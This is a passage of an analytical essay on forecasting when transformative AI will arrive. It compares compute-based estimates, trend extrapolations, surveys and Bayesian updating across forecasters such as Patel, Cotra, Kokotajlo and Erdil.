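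Patel's argument is stronger on what models will be able to do than on how quickly they will be adopted. A superintelligent researcher might solve continual learning in a week, but if regulators want five years of data on a drug's side effects, someone must persuade them to accept less or wait five years. Many other delays exist only because models are unreliable, since a firm that must check every output has little reason to reorganise around them. Those delays would shrink as soon as models became more reliable.

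Work that requires no licence and carries few safety risks, such as video editing and graphic design, would therefore provide the best test. If models reach a professional standard there and clients switch to them within a year or two, lack of ability was the main obstacle, which would support Patel's account. If most clients still haven't switched five years after models reach that standard, Kapoor and colleagues are right about organisations. A narrower test of Patel's loop is whether scores on new kinds of open-ended work start rising faster as AI research speeds up, without developers building training tasks for each kind. Tests of a single attempt can't settle this alone. Someone would also have to employ a model for six months, correct it as they would a person, and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first.

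## How forecasters arrive at a probability

Nobody has employed a model for six months and measured what it learned, so forecasters have to infer a date from what they can measure now. Some estimate how much compute transformative AI would need and calculate when developers will have it. Others extend trends in what models can do, or ask people who follow the field. Their published median dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

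### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to guess how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. She made several guesses. For one, she counted all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. For others, she assumed a network comparable to a human brain and varied whether it had to learn to plan over seconds or years. She then projected that effective compute would reach the required amount around 2050.

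That date now looks about twenty years too late, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of how quickly better methods would improve efficiency. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected better methods to raise efficiency by only about 30% a year, and they tripled it each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she expected. Her main source for the estimate was a study of image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

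Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the first growth rate and less than 12 at the second, which is 10.7-fold a year. The strange guesses about brains and evolution had much less effect on the forecast date, because at the second rate a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only a year.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so because she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and because progress had been surprisingly fast. Her method accounts for improvements in algorithms and hardware, so it is relevant to reading 3.

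### Where the figure of 10^35 FLOP comes from

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu objected that Cotra's estimate covered more than 20 orders of magnitude and was hard to test before human-level AI arrived. Their Direct Approach bases its estimate on text instead of the brain. It assumes that if experts can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model must be at least as competent as the person. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example that if nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI wrote a code repository, the AI can program.

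As the Chinchilla example showed, the smaller the gap between a model's loss, L, and the irreducible loss, E, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge knows the probability that a person would write each token and the probability that the model would. It starts at even odds and, after every token, multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the person's probability divided by the model's. On human text, the natural logarithm of these odds rises by L − E per token on average. When the gap is small, it falls at about the same rate on text by the model.

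The judge is 90% sure when the odds reach 9 to 1, which means a logarithm of 2.2. Real judges miss most of the clues, so they need *s* times as much text. The length at which a real judge becomes 90% sure is therefore roughly

k ≈ s × 2.2 / (L − E)

An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. If *s* is 10, the gap has to fall to 10 × 2.2 / 5,600, or 0.0039, before the judge needs a whole paper to decide. By Hoffmann's original formula, reaching that gap takes about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, close to the 10^35 that Patel's Skeptic assumed. The table gives the results for other values of *s* and for the corrected constants.

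| Text the judge needs, relative to an ideal judge (*s*) | Original constants (FLOP) | Corrected constants (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^38 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^32 |
| 53 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 290 | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |

Epoch polled its own staff to get a range for *s*. The median was 53, with about a 70% chance that the value lies between 10 and 290. Varying *s* alone across that range changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring *s* by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until they were 90% sure who wrote it. The last row is already doubtful, since GPT-4 used more compute than the corrected figure and was not transformative.

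The required length matters almost as much. With the original constants, doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute. Epoch's staff thought that transformative work might need anywhere from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. At the geometric mean of that range, about 21,000 tokens, the requirement is back to 3 × 10^34 FLOP even with the median judge.

Because the method gives only an upper bound, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* moves each estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. It then adds projections of spending, hardware and methods. The model produced a 57% chance of enough effective compute for transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, though Epoch warned that this was not its overall view. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one of its researchers put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%.

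The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, used about 10^27 FLOP. Four years of better methods might multiply its effective compute by 60 to 1,300, but the total would be at least 80,000 times smaller than 10^35. Yet AI systems have settled famous problems in mathematics and, by METR's estimate, helped to double the pace of Anthropic's research. They learned to do this partly through reinforcement learning, not by imitating people more closely. The figure of 10^35 may still be a valid upper bound for reading 1, but it is of very little use for estimating how much compute useful research needs.

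### Extending the trends

Forecasters who extend a trend in ability have to decide how much ability is enough, though they don't need to guess a compute requirement. In March 2026, the leading model had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. One member of the *AI 2027* team put the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers at a month and a half of work, and another put it at ten years.

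| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (250 working hours) | Late 2028 | Late 2030 |
| 10 years (20,000 working hours) | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 |

The four-month doubling is the recent pace and the seven-month doubling is METR's average for 2019 to 2025.

The *AI 2027* team also gave about 40% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* shows what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

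4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the team's program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026. The team had also allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although it affected the result more than almost anything else.

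The team's best defence is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. This supports expecting some faster-than-exponential curve, but not one that reaches infinity in 45 months. titotal's criticism is right about this model, but it doesn't show that the dates were too early.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did. The previous model assumed that a given speed-up in research would keep progress faster forever, even as good ideas became harder to find. It also left out the compute that experiments need. Correcting such errors changed the forecast more than any new evidence about AI did.

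The new model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls how quickly the doublings shorten can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses only eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour produces 1/(1 − *f*) times as much. At 50% automation, each researcher does the work of two, and at 99%, the work of a hundred. More research makes software more efficient, which raises *f* further.

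In the simpler model's median case, AI research is 99% automated in 2032. The date slips past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns to research diminish quickly. METR made the fairly cautious assumptions that AI never automates the last few tasks and that compute growth slows after 2029. But the model's starting values are educated guesses, and METR could not test the model on the past because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

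*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to date the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. One extrapolates the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

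The third method extrapolates revenue growth. The December 2025 version started from about $20 billion a year at a leading company, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in 2038, and if it grew 1.5-fold, in 2046. Every earlier technology industry stopped growing at such rates long before it reached that size.

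All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Team members also disagreed considerably about the later dates.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
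| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so the team would give later dates for what it expects to actually happen.

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The team now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and its members' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

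One method behind the new forecast kept only the runs of the old model that matched the speed-up. This relies heavily on the fastest few percent of runs from a model that had just underpredicted progress. The mismatch might mean that the world is on one of those fast paths, but it might also mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. The team also used several simpler methods, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they all rely on the same recent period of rapid progress.

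All these models forecast the automation of programming or AI research, so their forecasts are evidence about reading 4. To estimate a date for transformative AI, forecasters must still add the time it takes for automation to spread to the rest of the economy.

### Surveys and markets

Surveys draw on more people and fewer assumptions, but as the AI Impacts survey showed, their results depend heavily on the question.

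| Survey or market | What it asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task, or in every occupation | 50% by 2047, or by 2116 |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will yield AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (LEAP), 2026 | AGI by the panel's strict definition, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |
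| Metaculus and Manifold, combined in late 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |

AI Impacts also found that researchers' answers depended on whether it asked for the probability of an event by a certain year or the year by which the event would reach a certain probability. The AI Futures Project takes such effects as a sign that most of the researchers had not thought much about the question.

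The AAAI, an association of AI researchers, asked the question closest to "scaling alone". Its 475 respondents, mostly academics, judged "current AI approaches" without a date or a detailed definition. Someone who expected a language model with continual learning to automate most office work by 2032 could still have answered "very unlikely", because continual learning isn't a current approach. The 76% is therefore evidence against readings 1 and 2, but much weaker evidence on reading 3. The panel published its report in March 2025, before most of the progress on research mathematics.

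Forecasting sites give users a reason to think harder by scoring them on accuracy, but this requires questions that someone can settle. Metaculus has long asked, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and score well on exam and programming benchmarks. It must also be able to direct the assembly of a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. A system could be capable of either assembling the car or automating most office work without being capable of the other.

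The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the most useful survey figure for 2040, because it defines AGI in terms close to real work. The panel puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at about one in four, assuming it arrives this century, so the unconditional chance is somewhat lower.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters can also divide the path to transformative AI into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the estimates. The probabilities here are invented, but they follow the direction of the evidence on each step.

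| Step, if the earlier ones succeed | Reading 1 | Reading 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute keeps growing quickly until 2030 | 80% | 80% |
| Training data keep up | 15% | 80% |
| Ability generalises to most paid work before 2040 | 20% | 65% |
| Adoption transforms the economy by 2040 | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 1% | 29% |

The two readings match on compute, and most of the difference between their results comes from data and generalisation. If transformative AI is defined by ability alone, the last step is not needed, and the results rise to 2% and 42%.

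Multiplying the probabilities of many stages often gives too low an estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and got 0.4%. Epoch's researcher gave 47% for nearly the same event and deadline.

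One cause is that the steps are correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of four steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying the four averages gives 24%. But the true chance of passing all four is the average of 0.95^4 and 0.45^4, which is 43%. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so it should raise the estimate for the next step. Forecasters who try to estimate each step given the earlier successes may still not raise their estimates enough, because it is hard to imagine a world in which three uncertain steps have already succeeded.

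The other cause is that a step may not be necessary. For example, progress could continue despite a shortage of training text if reinforcement learning made up for it. Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's forecast on similar grounds, arguing that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster in the meantime. According to Astral Codex Ten, no replacement has appeared because deep learning turned out to be fast enough, but Yudkowsky was right that having more than one route made an early date more likely.

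These corrections don't make every long chain of steps wrong. If four steps are all necessary, the chance of passing them all can't be higher than that of the least likely one. A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to success and giving each a few percent, when they would all fail for the same reason.

The correction for other routes also depends on the question. If reading 3 fails in the example, there might still be a 20% chance that a quite different method produces transformative AI by 2040. Since reading 3 fails in 71% of cases, this adds about 14 percentage points to the 29%, giving 43% for transformative AI by any means. It doesn't change the chance that reading 3 is true, and a success that depended on better algorithms would not count for reading 1 either.

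## What has moved the estimates and what would move them next

Estimates like these have to change as results come in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

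The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the estimate, however impressive it is.

### Updating Patel's 70%

Patel's 2023 estimate gives Believer odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, if we ignore the outcomes he left out. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous open problems. Suppose such proofs had a 40% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if Believer was right, and a 5% chance if Skeptic was right. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises the odds to 18.7 and the probability that Believer is right from 70% to 95%.

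The 5% is the doubtful input. It fits the views of the Skeptic of 2023, who called models' reasoning mediocre and thought reinforcement learning could not improve it. In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predicted. A sceptic who held that view would think spectacular proofs quite likely even if language models never learn to do most jobs.

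| Chance of the proofs if Believer is right | If Skeptic is right | Likelihood ratio | Patel's 70% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 95% |
| 40% | 20% | 2 | 82% |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 70% |

Nobody recorded such probabilities in 2023, so it is tempting to pick convenient ones now. Patel complained at the time that sceptics could explain GPT-4 as a kind of lookup table, but none of them had predicted it. Believers have the same problem. Patel's Believer expected further scaling to produce models that speed up AI research, but didn't say when a model would prove a famous theorem.

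One likelihood from 2026 comes from a forecast made beforehand. In August, the AI Futures Project's model gave a chance of under 4% to the speed-up later inferred from METR's report. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in that model and thought a faster rival model would have given the speed-up a 20% chance. Using 4% for the original model, the odds on it fall from 4 to 0.8, and confidence in it drops to 44%. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

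Evidence for reading 3 can leave the probability of reading 1 almost unchanged, or even lower it. Suppose a forecaster starts with 5% on reading 1, 65% on reading 3 without reading 1, and 30% on Skeptic. The proofs depended on reinforcement learning and a great deal of inference compute, so they are no more likely if pretraining alone is enough than if reading 3 is true without reading 1. If their likelihood is 40% under reading 3 and 5% under Skeptic, reading 1 rises only because Skeptic becomes less likely.

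Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations shifts the estimates differently, toward the view that progress also needs better methods. This assumes the disclosure had a 40% chance if that view is right, 10% if more pretraining is enough, and 20% if Skeptic is right.

| | At the start | After the proofs alone | After Kaplan's disclosure alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
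| Reading 1 | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Reading 3, which includes reading 1 | 70% | 95% | 82% |

All these inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Someone who hears that "scaling is working" in 2026 should ask which column the news belongs in.

### How Patel changed his mind

Patel told Limitless that he lowered his estimate from 70% to 60% after thinking about the abilities models still lacked, and because of a general sense that things take longer than people expect. No single result prompted the change.

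Patel's own attempts to use the models had a larger effect. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he described spending perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. The models were "5/10" at these tasks and did not improve with feedback, so he still hired people. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

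Patel's essay also gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, by 2028. He gave the same odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role by 2032. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him to expect the tax agent by the end of 2026. Patel's 2028 date looks closer so far, since no model has met Epoch's standard for employees on Epoch's own office tasks.

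Patel put the chance of human-like learning by 2032 at 50% and the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. The second figure is only slightly higher because he expected the chance per year to fall sharply after 2030, when compute growth slows.

In December 2025, Patel still expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He also rejected the idea that companies could first build an automated AI researcher and leave it to solve the problem. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve what people had failed to solve for most of a century.

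Eleven months later, his forecast centred on that shortcut. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He was impressed by how fast models had improved at mathematics, from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem two years later. He also cited METR's report and Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February.

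Patel revised his opinion of current models much less, and still thinks their missing learning abilities hold them back. He changed his mind about how developers would supply those abilities, so this is mostly an update on reading 4. The 2026 evidence supports part of that update, because AI is clearly speeding up research. But no AI system has yet discovered a human-like way to learn, so the step he had called implausible remains untested.

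### Kokotajlo's dates went out and came back

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Kokotajlo put his median for an intelligence explosion at 2028, a year later than his median when he was writing the scenario.

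The forecast dates then moved even later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the team expected autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at 65% of the scenario's pace in February, then raised the figure to about 75% in July with more data.

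By April, Kokotajlo's forecast had returned to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. New measurements led him to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling, the lower requirement alone accounts for about six months of the roughly eighteen-month shift, so a good part of the shift came from a change in his judgement about the target.

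In August, the date moved to November 2027. After METR's report, the whole team expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. The team estimated that the speedup in research was five months ahead of the scenario, even though the measured predictions had been running late.

Such reversals are consistent with good forecasting. If a forecaster's dates always move in the same direction, the next move is predictable and the forecaster should already have made it. Patel broke this rule in 2023 when he wrote that whatever the companies were keeping secret would probably shorten his timelines. If he believed that, he should already have shortened them. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint about the reaction to METR's report, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing a similar pace for months and people should have made a large part of the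 update earlier.

### Hassabis, Legg, Karpathy and Christiano

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis now expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". The latest date in his forecast moved only from April 2030 to October 2029, so most of the apparent change comes from the 18 months between the two reports.

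Legg's estimate has been even steadier. Since at least 2011, he has predicted human-level AI around 2028. In November 2026, Digg reported that he gave a provisional 65% to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. If his earlier forecast was an even chance of the same thing, all the evidence since then amounts to a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

In October 2025, Karpathy forecast that agents would take a decade, by which he meant agents that could work as an employee or intern does, as the programmer Willison pointed out. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy arrived at the forecast by averaging his intuitions from 15 years of watching such predictions. That experience gives the forecast some weight, but a forecast based on averaged intuitions is hard to update because it isn't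 tied to particular results. It also predates all the results of 2026.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives one of the highest short-term estimates, about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

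### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil gave a range of 10–20% over the next three years.

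Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mostly over what Erdil calls the software-only singularity, in which the loop described in reading 4 keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and data. In that scenario, the gains would continue for many orders of magnitude, and the field might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to disappear soon afterwards.

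Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and an even chance is odds of 1 to 1. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would therefore raise his estimate to 50%, so it makes sense that both men regarded the gap as fairly small. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so even the more sceptical of the two gives it about an even chance by the date in Patel's question. Full automation is also a more demanding standard than most definitions of transformative AI.

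Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true, they won't do much to settle the argument, because Kokotajlo would expect the same things.

Whether AI research is fully automated in 2027 is a better test. Suppose the chance is 55% on Kokotajlo's view and 15% on Erdil's. If it happens, the odds favoring Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's rise 3.7-fold. If it doesn't, they fall only by about half, because even on Kokotajlo's view there was a 45% chance that it wouldn't. One year without full automation would not refute his view, but three in a row would come close.

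### Errors in updating

The November forecasts rely heavily on one report, so they are less independent than they look. If METR's findings have a likelihood ratio of 2, updating on them once raises a 70% probability to 82%. Counting five forecasters' reactions to those findings as five independent pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to almost 99%.

The forecasters also influence each other. Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on much of the November essay, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers. The forecasters can still disagree about the report they share, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

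It is better to ask what such a report implies about each claim separately, as Davidson does. Davidson updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an explosion afterwards.

Sceptics have a reputation for naming a new missing ability whenever models acquire the last one. Patel defends some of this. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he had been wrong about what such work requires. That is a reasonable lesson, but a sceptic who said models would never reason should still become less confident when they do, before naming the next obstacle.

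Believers also change what counts as success. Some declare that AGI has arrived under a weaker definition, or defend "scaling" with evidence about better methods. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder after an impressive model came out, though the lower requirement may well be right. In December 2025, Patel expected that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars and he would still be listing things they needed for AGI, but his new forecast contradicts that.

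Reacting to every new model is a simpler mistake. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a month of ordinary progress adds about 1.2 points, while Epoch's and Anthropic's versions of the index can differ by two points for the same model. We therefore learn very little when a model beats the record by two points. ryan_greenblatt avoided this mistake in 2025 by saying in advance what very fast progress would look like, then checking. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but it had not made the large jump expected in the fast scenario.

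### Results that would change the estimates

Thresholds are most useful if people choose them before the results arrive. The ones below are rough, but believers and sceptics should give clearly different probabilities to most of them being met.

| What to watch | Would shorten estimates | Would lengthen estimates | Link it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss against compute | A run with ten times the compute lands on the curve from smaller runs | It achieves less than half the predicted fall | Compute to loss |
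| Reinforcement learning and tasks without a checker | METR's staff find half of the evaluations that models design useful (none so far) | Still none by the end of 2028 | Training to general ability |
| Continual learning | After six months in a job, a model makes half as many mistakes as a new copy with the same notes | No measurable advantage by 2030 | Ability to whole jobs |
| Compute spending | Large cloud companies spend $1.5 trillion in 2027 and 50% more in 2028 | 2027 spending falls below the $957 billion forecast for 2026 | Money to compute |
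| AI's share of research | Claude leads 75% of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, with progress at least twice the old pace | The share rises, but the speed-up drops below 1.3 | Ability to faster research |
| Real work | 50% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027 (16.1% in July 2026) | Under 30% at the end of 2028 | Ability to economic effect |
| Regulation or an agreed slowdown | No binding limit on frontier development by the end of 2028 | The US and China agree on limits that each can verify | Timing of every step |

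The loss test matters most for reading 1. A good result would hardly change estimates for reading 3, because most people on both sides expect it. A bad result would surprise them and so change those estimates more.

Continual learning could move the estimates furthest. In a comment on Patel's June essay, ryan_greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10^23 operations. GPT-6 Astra's training took roughly 3,000 times as many. If developers found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, they would already have enough chips to give a model far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. But ryan_greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched people at learning on the job, so a lack of progress on continual learning would not rule out reading 4.

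AI's share of research needs two measurements because "leads" is Anthropic's own label. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

A member of the AI Futures Project expects new data to reduce uncertainty on average, but says uncertainty could grow if progress disappoints. The remaining probability would then be spread over later years, when compute and research staff grow more slowly.

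### What a deliberate slowdown would do

The shortest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though several of the forecasters want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better frontier methods until their security and their ability to control the systems catch up. If governments or companies take this advice, the forecasts will look too early even if they were right about the technology.

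In 2025, Patel doubted that the world would decide not to build AGI, because each company and country had such strong incentives to build it. But he told Limitless that people underestimated the coming backlash, and that the treatment of data centres and copyright could hold back American developers. A measure that only blocked data centre sites would mainly slow the growth of compute. A limit on research would slow improvements in methods, which matter more for reading 3.

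The effect of a pause on a 2040 forecast depends on how the forecast spreads probability across the years. If a pause delays everything by three years, the probability by 2040 becomes what it would otherwise have been by 2037. That changes little in a forecast like Patel's in 2025, where the yearly chance falls sharply after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast rises from 25% by 2039 to 50% by 2050, or about 2.3 percentage points a year, so the same delay would lower its 2040 probability by around 7 points. Erdil's median would move to 2043.

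A three-year pause might delay AI by less than three years, because chips and ideas can accumulate in the meantime. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly after a long stall. An agreement that also limited data centres would leave developers with less computing power to catch up with after the pause.

A slowdown would also make a failure to reach transformative AI by 2040 weaker evidence against scaling. If governments stop frontier training in 2028 and the economy looks much the same twelve years later, that outcome will be little evidence either way, because it would be about equally likely whether Believer or Skeptic was right.
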